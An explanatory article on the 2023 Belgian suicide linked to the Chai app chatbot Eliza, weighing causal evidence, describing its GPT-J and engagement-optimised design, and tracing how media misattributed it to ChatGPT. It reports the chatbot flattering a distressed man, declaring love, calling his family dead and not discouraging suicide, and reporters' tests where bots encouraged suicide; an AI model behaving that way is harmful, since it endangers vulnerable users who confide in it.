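# The 2023 Belgian suicide case and its false attribution to ChatGPT

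## What the widow and the chat excerpts said

In March 2023 the newspaper La Libre Belgique reported that a Belgian man in his thirties, a father of two, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot named Eliza. Some news outlets then wrongly named ChatGPT or its maker, OpenAI. The man talked to Eliza on the Chai app, whose maker, Chai Research, had built Eliza's model from GPT-J, which OpenAI did not make. Whether the conversations caused his death is much harder to establish. The public evidence on that is mostly his widow's testimony and a few lines of chat.

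Anyone thinking about suicide can call Belgium's Suicide Line on 1813 or look up a service in another country through the Find A Helpline directory.

### Chatbots, language models and companion apps

A chatbot is a program that people converse with in text or speech. Most recent ones run on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model estimates how probable each possible next word is given the conversation so far, adds one of the more likely words, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* (2023), an essay by the reporter Lam Thuy Vo prompted by the Belgian case, likens this to how a search engine completes a half-typed query. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), described language models as "programs for generating plausible sounding text"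 that have no empathy and no understanding of the situation they are in. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a reply is true or good for the person reading it, so developers have to add safeguards through further training or separate filters.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, is a general assistant that people use to get answers and draft text, while companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters. According to Vice, Chai users could choose "your goth friend" or "possessive girlfriend", or write their own persona, and the default bot was Eliza. The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) reported that Chai users averaged 72 minutes a day on the app in September 2024. Users of its competitor Character.ai averaged 93 minutes, nearly eight times the average for ChatGPT. The phrase "chatbot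 companion" reached the mainstream only in 2023, according to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026), so many readers of the first reports would not have known what kind of product Eliza was.

The chatbot's name, Eliza, can also cause confusion. Joseph Weizenbaum published a conversation program called ELIZA at MIT in 1966, but it has no connection with Chai's software. It followed rules that turned users' own words into replies, yet people confided in it. The tendency to credit a program with understanding and feelings is now called the ELIZA effect.

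### Claire's account

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) appeared on 28 March. It drew on a two-hour interview with the widow and her parents, and on the chat logs, which the family let the newspaper read. La Libre gave the couple the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire. Claire wanted to shield her children from publicity and to speak so that other people would not go through what her husband had. He had died a few weeks earlier, but she would not give the date.

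Claire said everything had been fine until about two years before. Pierre was a researcher in the health sector, and his employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. His enthusiasm faded, the results of his latest publication disappointed him, and he put the thesis aside. He began reading everything he could find about climate change, and always kept *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of the planet's resources, within reach. She called it an obsession. He withdrew from his family and became very religious. He told her that he no longer saw any human solution to global warming and had placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence.

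About a year before his death, well before he found Eliza, he was doing so badly that Claire pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything and, as Claire remembered it, told him he was "an original".

Pierre began talking to Eliza six weeks before he died. He told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she had no cause to worry, and at first she paid little attention. He then typed more and more, on his phone and his laptop, until nothing else seemed to matter to him. Claire compared Eliza to a drug that he took morning and evening. The family found and read the saved conversations only after his death. When asked whether he would have ended his life without those six weeks of conversations, Claire said no, and that she was convinced he would still be alive without Eliza.

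### How the story reached the newspaper

The family reached the press through Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics and law of AI at Vlerick Business School. Claire's father had seen her on *Terzake*, a current-affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT. In a discussion of the rise of ChatGPT, she argued that the public should be able to demand more accountability from the technology giants. Claire's father wrote to her about his son-in-law. She met the family, put them in touch with La Libre and sat in on the interview.

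The newspaper also published an interview with De Ketelaere about the logs, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023). The early exchanges seemed ordinary to her. Later she noticed exclamation marks and outbursts such as "Oh, God no…", and she concluded that somebody was amusing himself with Pierre through the chatbot.

This part of her testimony is weak. She had read the developers' online discussions and found that their rules did not let them type replies live, although they could load samples of human dialogue into a bot and give it a jealous, naive or loving character. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can be expected to produce colloquial outbursts without anyone typing them. She also said it all happened on "the dark web", when Eliza was the default character of a commercial phone app. But she was clear that the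 product was not ChatGPT. She told Lovens that the personality settings and the lack of control over them were the sign of "a different world from ChatGPT", even though La Libre's introduction to the main story used the phrase "ChatGPT technology".

### The published excerpts

La Libre printed a handful of single lines and one continuous exchange of thirteen short turns from six weeks of chats. The chats began soberly, with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology might do about them. The newspaper read far more than it printed, and outsiders cannot check its summary against the logs. According to that summary, Eliza's replies flattered Pierre, agreed with his reasoning almost every time, never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries.

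Eliza then began to declare affection for Pierre. When he asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her". When he worried about what would happen to his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. Later it wrote that it would stay with him forever and added, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise."

The Markup presented that sentence as the chatbot's encouragement when Pierre expressed suicidal thoughts. In La Libre, it follows the question about Claire, in a passage about love, and the newspaper did not say how close it was in the chat to any talk of suicide. The bargain for which the case became known, in which Pierre would sacrifice himself if Eliza agreed to look after the planet and save humanity, was also separated from its original context. La Libre printed no chat in which the two discuss it. The bargain comes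 from Claire's description of the logs, and she attributed the idea to Pierre. La Libre did not report what the chatbot wrote in response.

The longer exchange, which the newspaper presented as the last, is more damaging. It opens with Eliza's question about why Pierre had not acted sooner if he wanted to die. He answers that he was probably not ready, and adds that he had been suicidal once before, after a Bible verse that he took for a sign from Eliza. Asked later whether he still wants to join Eliza, he says yes. He asks for a hug and gets one in the reply, and the log ends there. None of the thirteen turns contains advice to wait, speak to somebody or call for help. *We will live as one in heaven*, Belga News Agency's English summary of the story, likewise described logs in which Pierre shared his suicidal thoughts and the chatbot made no attempt to dissuade him.

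The unpublished parts of the conversation may be worse than the published excerpts. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told the newspaper Le Soir, in remarks that Vice reprinted, that the conversation history included concrete exchanges about suicide. He thought it showed an emotional dependence so strong that it led the man to his death.

### Did the conversations cause the death?

VRT and the news magazine Knack had known about Pierre's case for weeks before La Libre reported it, but neither had been able to examine the link between the chatbot and the suicide objectively. Tim Verheyden, who covers technology and society for VRT, explained the broadcaster's position soon after the story broke.

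Before a planned interview with the widow, VRT sent background questions to an intermediary, an AI expert whom the family had contacted. Verheyden did not name the expert, but the description fits De Ketelaere. VRT asked about the company behind the chatbot, and whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have had a psychosis, or was taking psychotropic medication, which can itself affect behaviour. VRT was told that such questions were intrusive and sensational. It stayed out of the interview and, by Verheyden's account, was no longer welcome anyway. He thought that somebody was pushing a story "just a little too simple", and that the printed excerpt proved at most that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre.

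According to Verheyden, the intermediary refused on the grounds that the individual case mattered less than the purpose of telling it, which was to prompt a public discussion of how to prevent another such death. That discussion would cover what safeguards developers could build in, how the law could give such chatbots a higher risk rating, and how to warn people with little technical background. The questions also concerned a dead man's medical history and were put to his family, through a third party, in the first weeks of mourning.

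Verheyden had the better case on the narrow question of proof. If the conversations caused Pierre's death, he would have lived without them, and a log of the conversations cannot establish that by itself. Establishing it also requires some idea of where he was heading before they began. The public information about this is fragmentary and points to serious trouble: two years of deepening anxiety, isolation, an abandoned thesis, a sudden religious turn, and a trip to the emergency department. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a reader's translation of a report in the Flemish newspaper De Standaard, adds that he had a history of psychological difficulties, without further detail. He could also have spent more and more time with Eliza because he was already getting worse. The public does not know how long after the last exchange he died, since Claire withheld the date.

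La Libre's article is also slightly inconsistent about where Pierre's faith in AI came from. Near the end, it says Eliza convinced him that robots and artificial intelligence would save the planet. But Claire lists his hopes in AI among the changes of the preceding two years, before the chatbot enters her account. If her order of events is right, Eliza's replies reinforced a belief he already held.

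Claire's conviction still has some value as evidence. She lived with Pierre through the two years of anxiety and the six weeks, and she saw a difference between them that no outsider could have seen. Although the emergency visit weakens her view in one way, it also supports it, because a psychiatrist who examined him a year earlier did not think he needed treatment. Pierre's statement in the last exchange supports her too, since it ties an earlier suicidal moment to a supposed sign from Eliza. La Libre also reported that the psychiatrist Pierre consulted from time to time shared her view. His would be the most valuable opinion available if he had given it first-hand and with reasons, but the newspaper neither named nor quoted him, and he may have known little of the last six weeks. Belga News Agency's summary said he "treated" Pierre, which suggests closer contact than La Libre had described.

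Answers to VRT's questions would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. If Pierre did have a psychosis, a chatbot that agreed with everything he wrote and spoke of a shared paradise might have been more dangerous to him than to a healthy user, and both the illness and the chatbot could have contributed to his death. Verheyden's objection weakens the claim that Eliza alone explains the death much more than it weakens the claim that Eliza made things worse, which remains plausible but unproven.

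The two sides were closer on what the software should have done. De Ketelaere told Lovens that the chat should have stopped, or warned Pierre, as soon as the word suicide came up. Verheyden doubted that one could expect a chatbot to stop a suicide, but he agreed that it could refer people to prevention services and that this safeguard was missing. The failure is visible in the printed exchange, so this criticism doesn't depend on why Pierre died.

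Later summaries often dropped the distinction. The case's entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), has a summary labelled as AI-generated and classifies the death as having "directly resulted" from the system's use. La Libre's reporting supports only the weaker claim that the widow believed this and that a psychiatrist reportedly agreed.

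There is little doubt that the conversations took place. The family found them on Pierre's computer and phone, La Libre and De Ketelaere read them, and Chai Research's co-founders discussed the death with Vice without disputing that he had used their app. The published excerpts are good evidence of what those parts of the logs contained, but not of what Pierre would have done without the conversations. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public inquest report or court finding on the cause of his death, and nobody seems to have released a fuller transcript. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Belgian authorities had opened an investigation into Chai Research that July, but gave no outcome.

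## What software Eliza ran on

Several layers of software, made by different people, contributed to each reply Pierre received from Eliza. The research group EleutherAI built the underlying language model, GPT-J. Chai Research used a version further trained on fiction and was testing ways to pick replies that kept users talking. A persona text supplied the character, and the app added filters. ChatGPT was not one of these layers, although Chai's papers mention two other OpenAI products, a small older model and a content filter, in supporting roles.

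### GPT-J, the base model

A base model is a language model that has been through only its first and largest round of training. It can continue a text, but nobody has yet adapted it to a particular job. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes. EleutherAI followed the same general design and trained its own model from scratch. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) called the model a "clone", which can mislead because GPT-J contained none of GPT-3's weights.

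Training took five weeks, according to VentureBeat's *EleutherAI claims new NLP model approaches GPT-3-level performance*. It covered about 400 billion tokens (words and parts of words) from the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of academic papers, code, online forums and other text. EleutherAI then released the model for free under a licence that allows commercial use.

GPT-J has about 6 billion weights, compared with 175 billion in the largest GPT-3. Hugging Face's documentation page, *GPT-J 6B*, reports that it scored 69.7% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A GPT-3 model of similar size scored 70.3%, and the largest scored 76.2%. GPT-J can take in 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) at a time. If Chai kept that limit and the app did not feed older messages back in, the model could not access most of what Pierre had written in earlier weeks. That would make it hard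 to interpret the conversations as a plan the chatbot pursued over six weeks.

On the same page, EleutherAI warns developers not to deploy GPT-J without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. It adds that GPT-J will not respond as ChatGPT does, because OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions. The page's edit history, EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* (2021), shows no change between October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 29 March 2023, the day after La Libre's story. EleutherAI must therefore have written the comparison with ChatGPT after Pierre's death. It probably added the deployment warning at the same time, so the warning is not good evidence that Chai ignored EleutherAI's advice. EleutherAI gave no reason for the edit in the page's history.

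### Fine-tuning for engagement

Chai's engineers described their system in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), a paper from March 2023, the month the story broke. They used a GPT-J model that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, in this case novels and other literature. They had found that ordinary dialogue data produced bland replies and that fiction produced more captivating ones. This training makes the chatbot's declarations of eternal love less surprising. The paper links to a copy of the model under an account named hakurei, not Chai's own, so someone outside the company may have done the fine-tuning.

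Chai then worked on making the replies more engaging, and its co-founders told Vice that they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual form of this technique, people compare or rate a sample of a model's replies. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge new replies. The language model then writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

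What the language model learns depends on what the scores measure. Chai's scores measured engagement, whereas OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT credits the technique with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful output.

Irvine and colleagues considered paid raters slow and expensive, so they took most of their feedback from what users did in the app. In the setup that retained users best, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least two more messages and did not press the button for a different reply. They trained reward models on millions of such examples to estimate the probability that a reply was engaging, given the recent conversation. For each user message, GPT-J generated four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest estimated probability.

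The reward models in these tests were mostly versions of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3 that OpenAI had released openly. An OpenAI model could therefore have helped choose replies on Chai's app, but it did not write them.

In one experiment, Chai split new users into groups, gave one group the plain chatbot and the others versions with different reward models, and followed them for thirty days. A reward model trained only to predict whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of users still active on day thirty, by 12.1%. Adding the second signal, that the user had not asked for a different reply, lengthened conversations by less, 16.8%, but raised retention by 30.3%. These are relative gains, so a 30% increase would take retention from 10% to 13%, for example. The largest gain in conversation length reported across the paper's tests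 was 70%. The paper is visibly a draft, with the letter X in place of several figures, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

These signals do not distinguish a user who is enjoying a conversation from one who is becoming dependent on it. A person in distress who types morning and evening and never asks for a different reply would count as a success. The paper did not test whether its reward models favoured flattery or agreement. They may well have, since people have less reason to reject a reply that agrees with them, but language models can also be agreeable without reward models that favour it.

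Chai also described its method imprecisely to Vice. The system in the March paper chose among finished replies and left GPT-J's weights unchanged, so it involved no reinforcement learning in the strict sense. A timeline on Chai Research's website dates the company's first model trained with reinforcement learning to May 2023, after Pierre's death.

### The persona and the app

On Chai's platform, a character such as Eliza is text that the model receives along with the user's messages, so thousands of characters could share one model. Vice reported that users who made characters could write the first message, list facts for the bot to remember and add a prompt to shape new conversations.

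The novelist Sheila Heti first talked to Eliza in the summer of 2022 and published some of their exchanges in The Paris Review's *Hello, World! Part One*. The character's status message was "I love to listen and help", and it opened by asking what was weighing on the user's mind. Chai did not market the app as a mental health service, as Vice noted, but this greeting invited users to share their troubles. Heti (2022) wrote that Chai's own developers made Eliza. But a search for the name on the app also brought up versions made by users, with different personalities, and it is unclear from the published accounts which one Pierre chose.

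Heti's later experience shows how much a chatbot's answers depend on its underlying model. She had made a character called Alice, which once told her it was born from an egg. After Chai changed its systems, according to Literary Hub's *Just a Little Blip*, Alice answered the same question by describing "advanced algorithms and neural networks".

The app was the outermost layer of the software. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reported that it filtered chats for sexually explicit content but let users switch the filter off. The app allowed 70 free messages a day and repeatedly prompted users to subscribe for €14 a month, which gave Chai a direct financial interest in longer conversations.

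Two papers that Chai published after the death describe more safeguards, but both have gaps in how they address suicide. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, April 2023) describes how the company removed unsafe examples from training data with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text. The categories it lists cover hate, sexual content and violence, but not self-harm. Its results also suggest that Chai did not have to lose users to improve safety. A model trained on all the replies users suggested, including unsafe ones, raised thirty-day retention by 27.6% over the starting model. Adding a filter for unsafe messages increased the gain to 34.5%.

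*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, June 2023) described an automatic check on new characters. The company ran logged conversations through each character and discarded it if a classifier judged its replies unsafe. The company measured progress by the share of words in real conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe terms, including terms for self-harm. That measure would miss a gently worded promise of a shared paradise to a suicidal man, and it could penalize a reply that mentioned suicide in order to offer help.

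### How Eliza differed from ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. On ChatGPT's launch page, OpenAI said it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests and was using its moderation tool to warn about or block some unsafe content. It acknowledged that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and that the tool would miss some cases. The table compares the two products as of early 2023.

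| | Eliza on the Chai app | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Language model that predicts the next token | Language model that predicts the next token |
| Developer of the product | Chai Research | OpenAI |
| Base model | GPT-J, from EleutherAI | A GPT-3.5 model, from OpenAI |
| Weights | EleutherAI's, free to download, then modified | OpenAI's own, not released |
| Later training | Fiction; engagement scores to select replies, in tests or from March 2023 | Human feedback, used partly to reduce harmful output |
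| Character | One of many personas | A single general assistant |
| Safety measures | Optional filter for sexual content; no suicide warning in De Standaard's March test | Trained refusals and a moderation tool, both imperfect |
| Purpose | Friendship and entertainment | Answering questions and drafting text |

"ChatGPT technology" is accurate only in the sense that Eliza and ChatGPT both ran on large language models, and the phrase would fit almost any other chatbot built on one at the time. ChatGPT might not have handled Pierre's messages well either, but OpenAI had at least trained it to refuse some harmful requests.

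### Which version Pierre used

Nothing published shows which version of Chai's system produced Eliza's replies to Pierre. He talked to Eliza for six weeks and died a few weeks before La Libre's story, so he probably began in January or early February. According to Chai's timeline, the company replaced open-source models with its first in-house model, which also had 6 billion weights, in February 2023, and in March deployed the system that picks the best of four replies. The model behind Eliza could therefore have changed during those six weeks.

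Chai also assigned users to different models for its experiments, so two people who opened the app on the same day might have talked to different ones. The June paper states that the company logs every conversation, so Chai could perhaps settle the question, but it does not appear to have done so publicly. The engagement paper is therefore strong evidence of what Chai was trying to build, but much weaker evidence of why Eliza wrote any particular line to Pierre.

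There is better evidence that Eliza was based on GPT-J. De Standaard and Vice both reported this, and Chai's June paper names GPT-J as the base of all the company's deployed chatbots.

### What Chai's founders said

Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's co-founders, told Vice that it would not be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for the death. He said that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His statement is credible because it runs against the company's interest and matches what its engineers had published that month. But he was describing how Chai designed the chatbot, and he could not establish why Pierre died. He may also have understated the role of other contributors, since the base model and the fiction both shaped what the chatbot could write.

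His co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the app had 5 million users and described Chai's model as one "that they can love". He said some users asked to marry the AI. Chai evidently knew that people were forming strong attachments to its characters and saw this as part of the product's appeal.

Beauchamp also said that the company had "worked around the clock" from the moment it heard of the suicide on a warning feature, which would show a helpful text beneath the chat when a user raised something unsafe. Rialan told De Standaard that the warnings had been running since Monday, 27 March, the day before La Libre's story. By then De Standaard had already sent him a screenshot of a Chai bot urging a reporter towards suicide. Chai has not said publicly when it learned of Pierre's death, so it is unclear whether the death or the reporter's screenshot prompted the work.

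### The reporters' tests

De Standaard ran its test before the story broke. Its reporters created a character named "Shirley", chose its personality and wrote to it while posing as a depressed person. Shirley tried a few times to cheer them up and then encouraged suicide. No warning appeared in this conversation or in an earlier one about suicide.

Vice tested the app after Chai announced the warning feature. Beauchamp had sent a picture of the feature working, in which a bot named Emiko answered a question about suicide with a hotline. Vice's reporter still obtained dangerous information about suicide. The article is inconsistent about how hard this was. It says at the start that it took very little prompting, but later says that the reporter explicitly asked for help to die.

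These tests show that Chai's system could encourage suicide in late March 2023 and could still give out dangerous information after the company announced its warnings. A few examples are enough to show this, because a safeguard that fails in a reporter's first few attempts is likely to fail for some of the app's millions of users too.

The reporters' conversations with Eliza don't reliably show how often it gave dangerous replies. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a consoling reply one time and a dangerous one the next. The reporters were also looking for failures and steered the conversations towards them. Even with careful counting, a handful of attempts is too few to estimate a rate. If a tester saw one warning in three tries, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

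The tests are also a poor guide to Pierre's conversations because Shirley had a different persona from Eliza, the model may have changed since his death, and nobody reproduced his six weeks of daily use.

Nobody can repeat the tests on the same system through today's app. Chai put models with 235 billion weights into service in December 2025, and Chai Research's news page now describes training on top of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion. The newer technology has not settled the safety question. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, examined four companion services, including Chai, and reported in March 2026 that most failed to refer users to appropriate support when chats turned to suicide or self-harm.

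## How ChatGPT came to be named

The confusion began with the first report of the death. La Libre wrote in the standfirst (the summary below the headline) of its main story on Tuesday 28 March 2023 that Pierre had "found refuge with Eliza, the name given to a chatbot using ChatGPT technology". In the article itself, La Libre mentioned ChatGPT only as the subject of the television discussion in which Claire's father had seen De Ketelaere. It described Eliza as the work of an American start-up and named neither Chai nor GPT-J, so the standfirst was the only clue to what software Pierre had used.

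The English wording comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. Its record of the case, *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, labels the text as an AI translation. The original French may have differed slightly, and the translation doesn't show whether La Libre later edited the line.

In La Libre's companion interview with De Ketelaere, published the same day, Lovens correctly told readers that Eliza's platform used GPT-J, and an editor's note explained that this was the open-source alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. De Ketelaere said the concern was "not so much ChatGPT" as developers who play with the minds of fragile people. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), a short follow-up on the government's reaction, called Eliza a chatbot from an American start-up and did not mention ChatGPT.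 The newspaper probably named ChatGPT in the standfirst as shorthand for readers who knew only one chatbot by name, not because it thought Pierre had used ChatGPT.

By Friday the wording had improved. *Des risques majeurs pour l’humanité* (Lovens, 2023) grouped Eliza with Replika, another companion app, and described Eliza's language model as "comparable" to that of OpenAI and ChatGPT. But the article was about the "ChatGPT tsunami" and appeared in a week when Italy blocked ChatGPT and an open letter called for a pause in AI development, so readers still encountered Pierre's death as part of a story about OpenAI.

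Lovens's account of the death had meanwhile become less careful, going beyond the excerpts that La Libre printed. He wrote that the app was at the origin of the suicide and that Eliza had urged Pierre to kill himself and join it in the afterlife.

### What "ChatGPT technology" could mean

The phrase is false if it means that Pierre was talking to ChatGPT or that OpenAI developed Eliza's model. GPT-J can't have been built on ChatGPT either, because EleutherAI released it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT opened to the public.

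The phrase is then accurate only in the loose sense that both chatbots ran on large language models, and most readers would not take it that way. A car with "Toyota technology" contains something from Toyota, so a reader in 2023 could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had supplied something to the makers of Eliza.

### The Brussels Times headline and its correction

The shorthand became a plain error when The Brussels Times, an English-language newspaper, ran the headline *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023). In the AI Incident Database's copy of the article, the text contradicts the headline. According to the text, the man "found refuge with ELIZA, the name given to a chatbot that uses GPT-J", a model from EleutherAI.

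That sentence is nearly a translation of La Libre's standfirst, with GPT-J in place of "ChatGPT technology". The most likely explanation is that the paper first translated the standfirst unchanged, perhaps adding that OpenAI was the developer, and then replaced the software's name without changing the headline.

A later copy supports this. In a note at the end, The Brussels Times said it had updated the article on Wednesday 29 March to correct an earlier statement that OpenAI had developed the chatbot's technology. The copy with the ChatGPT headline has neither that statement nor the note, and some of its other wording differs too. The article therefore probably went through at least three versions: one that credited OpenAI, one that credited EleutherAI under the old headline, and one with the note.

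The correction withdrew the claim about OpenAI but did not mention the headline, so it is unclear from the correction whether the paper ever removed ChatGPT's name from the headline. The article's web address still contains "chatgpt", and the AI Incident Database still lists the article under its original headline, although the database's own summary correctly names Chai as the developer.

The corrected text also kept a sentence about how OpenAI "itself" had admitted that ChatGPT can produce harmful and biased answers, which makes little sense in an article about Eliza. The paper still did not name Chai. The only developer it credited was EleutherAI, which had made the base model but neither the character nor the app, so a reader who trusted the correction could have wrongly blamed EleutherAI instead of OpenAI.

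### Two versions of the minister's words

The two copies also contain different quotations from Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, who had spoken with the family and commented publicly on 28 March. In the copy with the ChatGPT headline, Michel says that the "possibilities of ChatGPT are endless" and that the dangers of its use are also real. A reader who saw this under that headline could conclude that a member of the Belgian government had linked ChatGPT to the death.

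In the corrected copy, Michel says that the "popularisation of ChatGPT" has shown the public the potential of artificial intelligence as never before. He then says that the possibilities are endless, but that the danger of using "it" is also real. "It" is slightly ambiguous but most naturally refers to artificial intelligence. Here, Michel presents ChatGPT as the reason people had started paying attention to AI, and he does not identify the product that Pierre used.

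The longer version is probably closer to what he said. An editor in a hurry could easily merge two sentences and attach the remark to the wrong subject, but turning the short version into the long one would require inventing a sentence. Both may be translations, so neither is certain to be exact. La Libre and Belga News Agency also quoted passages about responsibility from Michel's written statement, and those passages did not mention ChatGPT.

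### How the wording spread

Later articles tended to share the strengths and faults of their sources. On 31 March, the Indian news site Firstpost published *Belgian man dies by suicide following long chats about climate change* (Das, 2023), which follows the corrected Brussels Times article almost sentence by sentence. It correctly names GPT-J and EleutherAI, omits Chai, and keeps both Michel's remark about ChatGPT and the line about OpenAI's admission. Das also swapped in synonyms inside the quotation marks. Michel's danger of "using" the technology became a risk of "misusing" it, which shifts some of the fault to the user.

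Other writers identified the product correctly but mentioned ChatGPT first. On the same day, *An AI chatbot pushed a Belgian man to suicide, it seems* (Pagad, 2023) opened with "ChatGPT models" as a new source of health advice before correctly identifying Chai and GPT-J. The Markup used ChatGPT as its example of a chatbot in the introductory summary of its April essay, directly above the story of Eliza. Neither article misidentifies the chatbot Pierre used, but a reader who only skimmed the opening lines might have remembered the wrong name.

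The website Stealth Optional called the product "ChatGPT competitor ChaiGPT", citing La Libre by way of The Times. The app's name is Chai, and it is unclear who came up with "ChaiGPT". That name sounds like a version of ChatGPT, although the word "competitor" indicates that it was a different product.

Stealth Optional made a worse mistake in quoting the chat. It presented Eliza's line about living together in paradise and the question of why Pierre had not acted sooner as a single statement, though La Libre had printed them in separate passages. Together they read like an invitation to die, but no such invitation appears in the published excerpts.

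The entry on the case in an official OECD database contains the same contradiction as the Brussels Times article. In its summary, Eliza is "powered by GPT-J", but a few lines below, in the explanation of why the case counts as an AI incident, the system is a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". Someone who reads only the explanation will get the wrong answer from a source that looks authoritative. The OECD labels both passages as AI-generated. Its monitor collects and classifies news reports automatically, so the software may have drawn on conflicting articles without anyone reconciling the results, but the OECD does not publish enough about the entry to confirm this.

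Social media posts probably also spread the error, but dated posts from that week that blame ChatGPT or OpenAI by name are hard to find. The psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, shared La Libre's story on Twitter with a plea to stop pretending that there were no risks. The part of his post that Verheyden quoted does not name a product.

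Nobody appears to have counted how many outlets or posts named ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database lists seven news reports on the case, and only the Brussels Times article has ChatGPT in its headline, but these reports were not chosen as a representative sample of the coverage.

### Reports that had it right

The correct information was available from the start. Belga News Agency reported in English that a US start-up had created Eliza with GPT-J, "the open-source alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3". The wording nearly matches the editor's note in La Libre's interview with De Ketelaere, so Belga may well have taken it from there. If so, Belga and The Brussels Times drew on the same newspaper on the same day but gave different descriptions of the software.

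De Standaard's reporters had downloaded the Chai app and written to its co-founder, which gave them an advantage over outlets that were summarising La Libre. The newspaper named Chai, GPT-J and EleutherAI, and described the technology as similar to that of the better-known ChatGPT. The word "similar" gave readers a familiar comparison without suggesting that OpenAI had any part in the product. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) was more explicit, calling GPT-J "similar but not identical" to the technology behind ChatGPT.

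Vice also spoke to Chai's founders. Its article, from its technology section Motherboard, dates from 30 March, according to AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* (2023), a summary that named the right app because it relied on Vice. The Vice article correctly reports that Chai had fine-tuned an open-source model, but calls that model, GPT-J, a "GPT-4 alternative". GPT-J is older than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in mid-March 2023. This minor error did not affect the identification of the product.

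The following week, Marcus published questions and answers about the case, because people had been asking him about it and the discussion was "not always anchored in facts". He wrote that the chatbot was GPT-J, not GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and that some headlines had been wrong. He also thought that causality could not be fully established, though there was some reason to believe the chatbot had contributed. His correction was itself incomplete, because he treated GPT-J as the chatbot and did not mention Chai. Readers can learn little from the base model's name about who decided that Eliza should be affectionate, or who left out a suicide warning.

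Outlets that named the correct software were no more careful about the cause of death. Euronews, for example, reported that Eliza had encouraged Pierre to act on his suicidal thoughts to "join" it and live together in paradise. This again combines lines from different parts of the published excerpts, and it makes a stronger causal claim than they support.

### The confusion with Weizenbaum's ELIZA

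A separate mistake concerns the chatbot's name. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) tested how general chatbots answer questions about a suicidal friend. Its introduction mentions the Belgian widow and says her husband died after encouragement from "Eliza (Joseph Weizenbaum), a chatbot". The paper names a product's maker in brackets, as in "Replika (Luka Inc)" in the next sentence, so it was crediting Pierre's chatbot to Weizenbaum.

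Weizenbaum died in 2008, more than a decade before EleutherAI released GPT-J. The error doesn't affect the study's results, which come from ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Bard and later chatbots, but it puts a false account of the case into the medical literature, where other researchers may copy it.

News reports had made the mistake easier by writing the chatbot's name in capitals. The Brussels Times, Das and Pagad all used "ELIZA", the usual spelling of Weizenbaum's program, so a researcher who searched for that name would find his program at once.

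Other writers distinguished the chatbot Eliza from the 1960s program it was named after. Marcus noted in his translation of the last exchange that Eliza was neither ChatGPT nor "the original 1965 system". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and European law, distinguishes "the GPT-J model Eliza" from the original, which it dates to 1964. It also compares them because both reflected users' own words back at them. The comparison reasonably describes how the conversations felt to a user, even though the programs worked in entirely different ways. The dates differ because Weizenbaum worked on ELIZA for some time before he published it in 1966.

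### Later lawsuits over ChatGPT

In March 2023 a headline linking ChatGPT to a suicide was unusual, and some readers would have looked for the details. Such a headline would seem familiar today because families have since sued over deaths they attribute to ChatGPT itself.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

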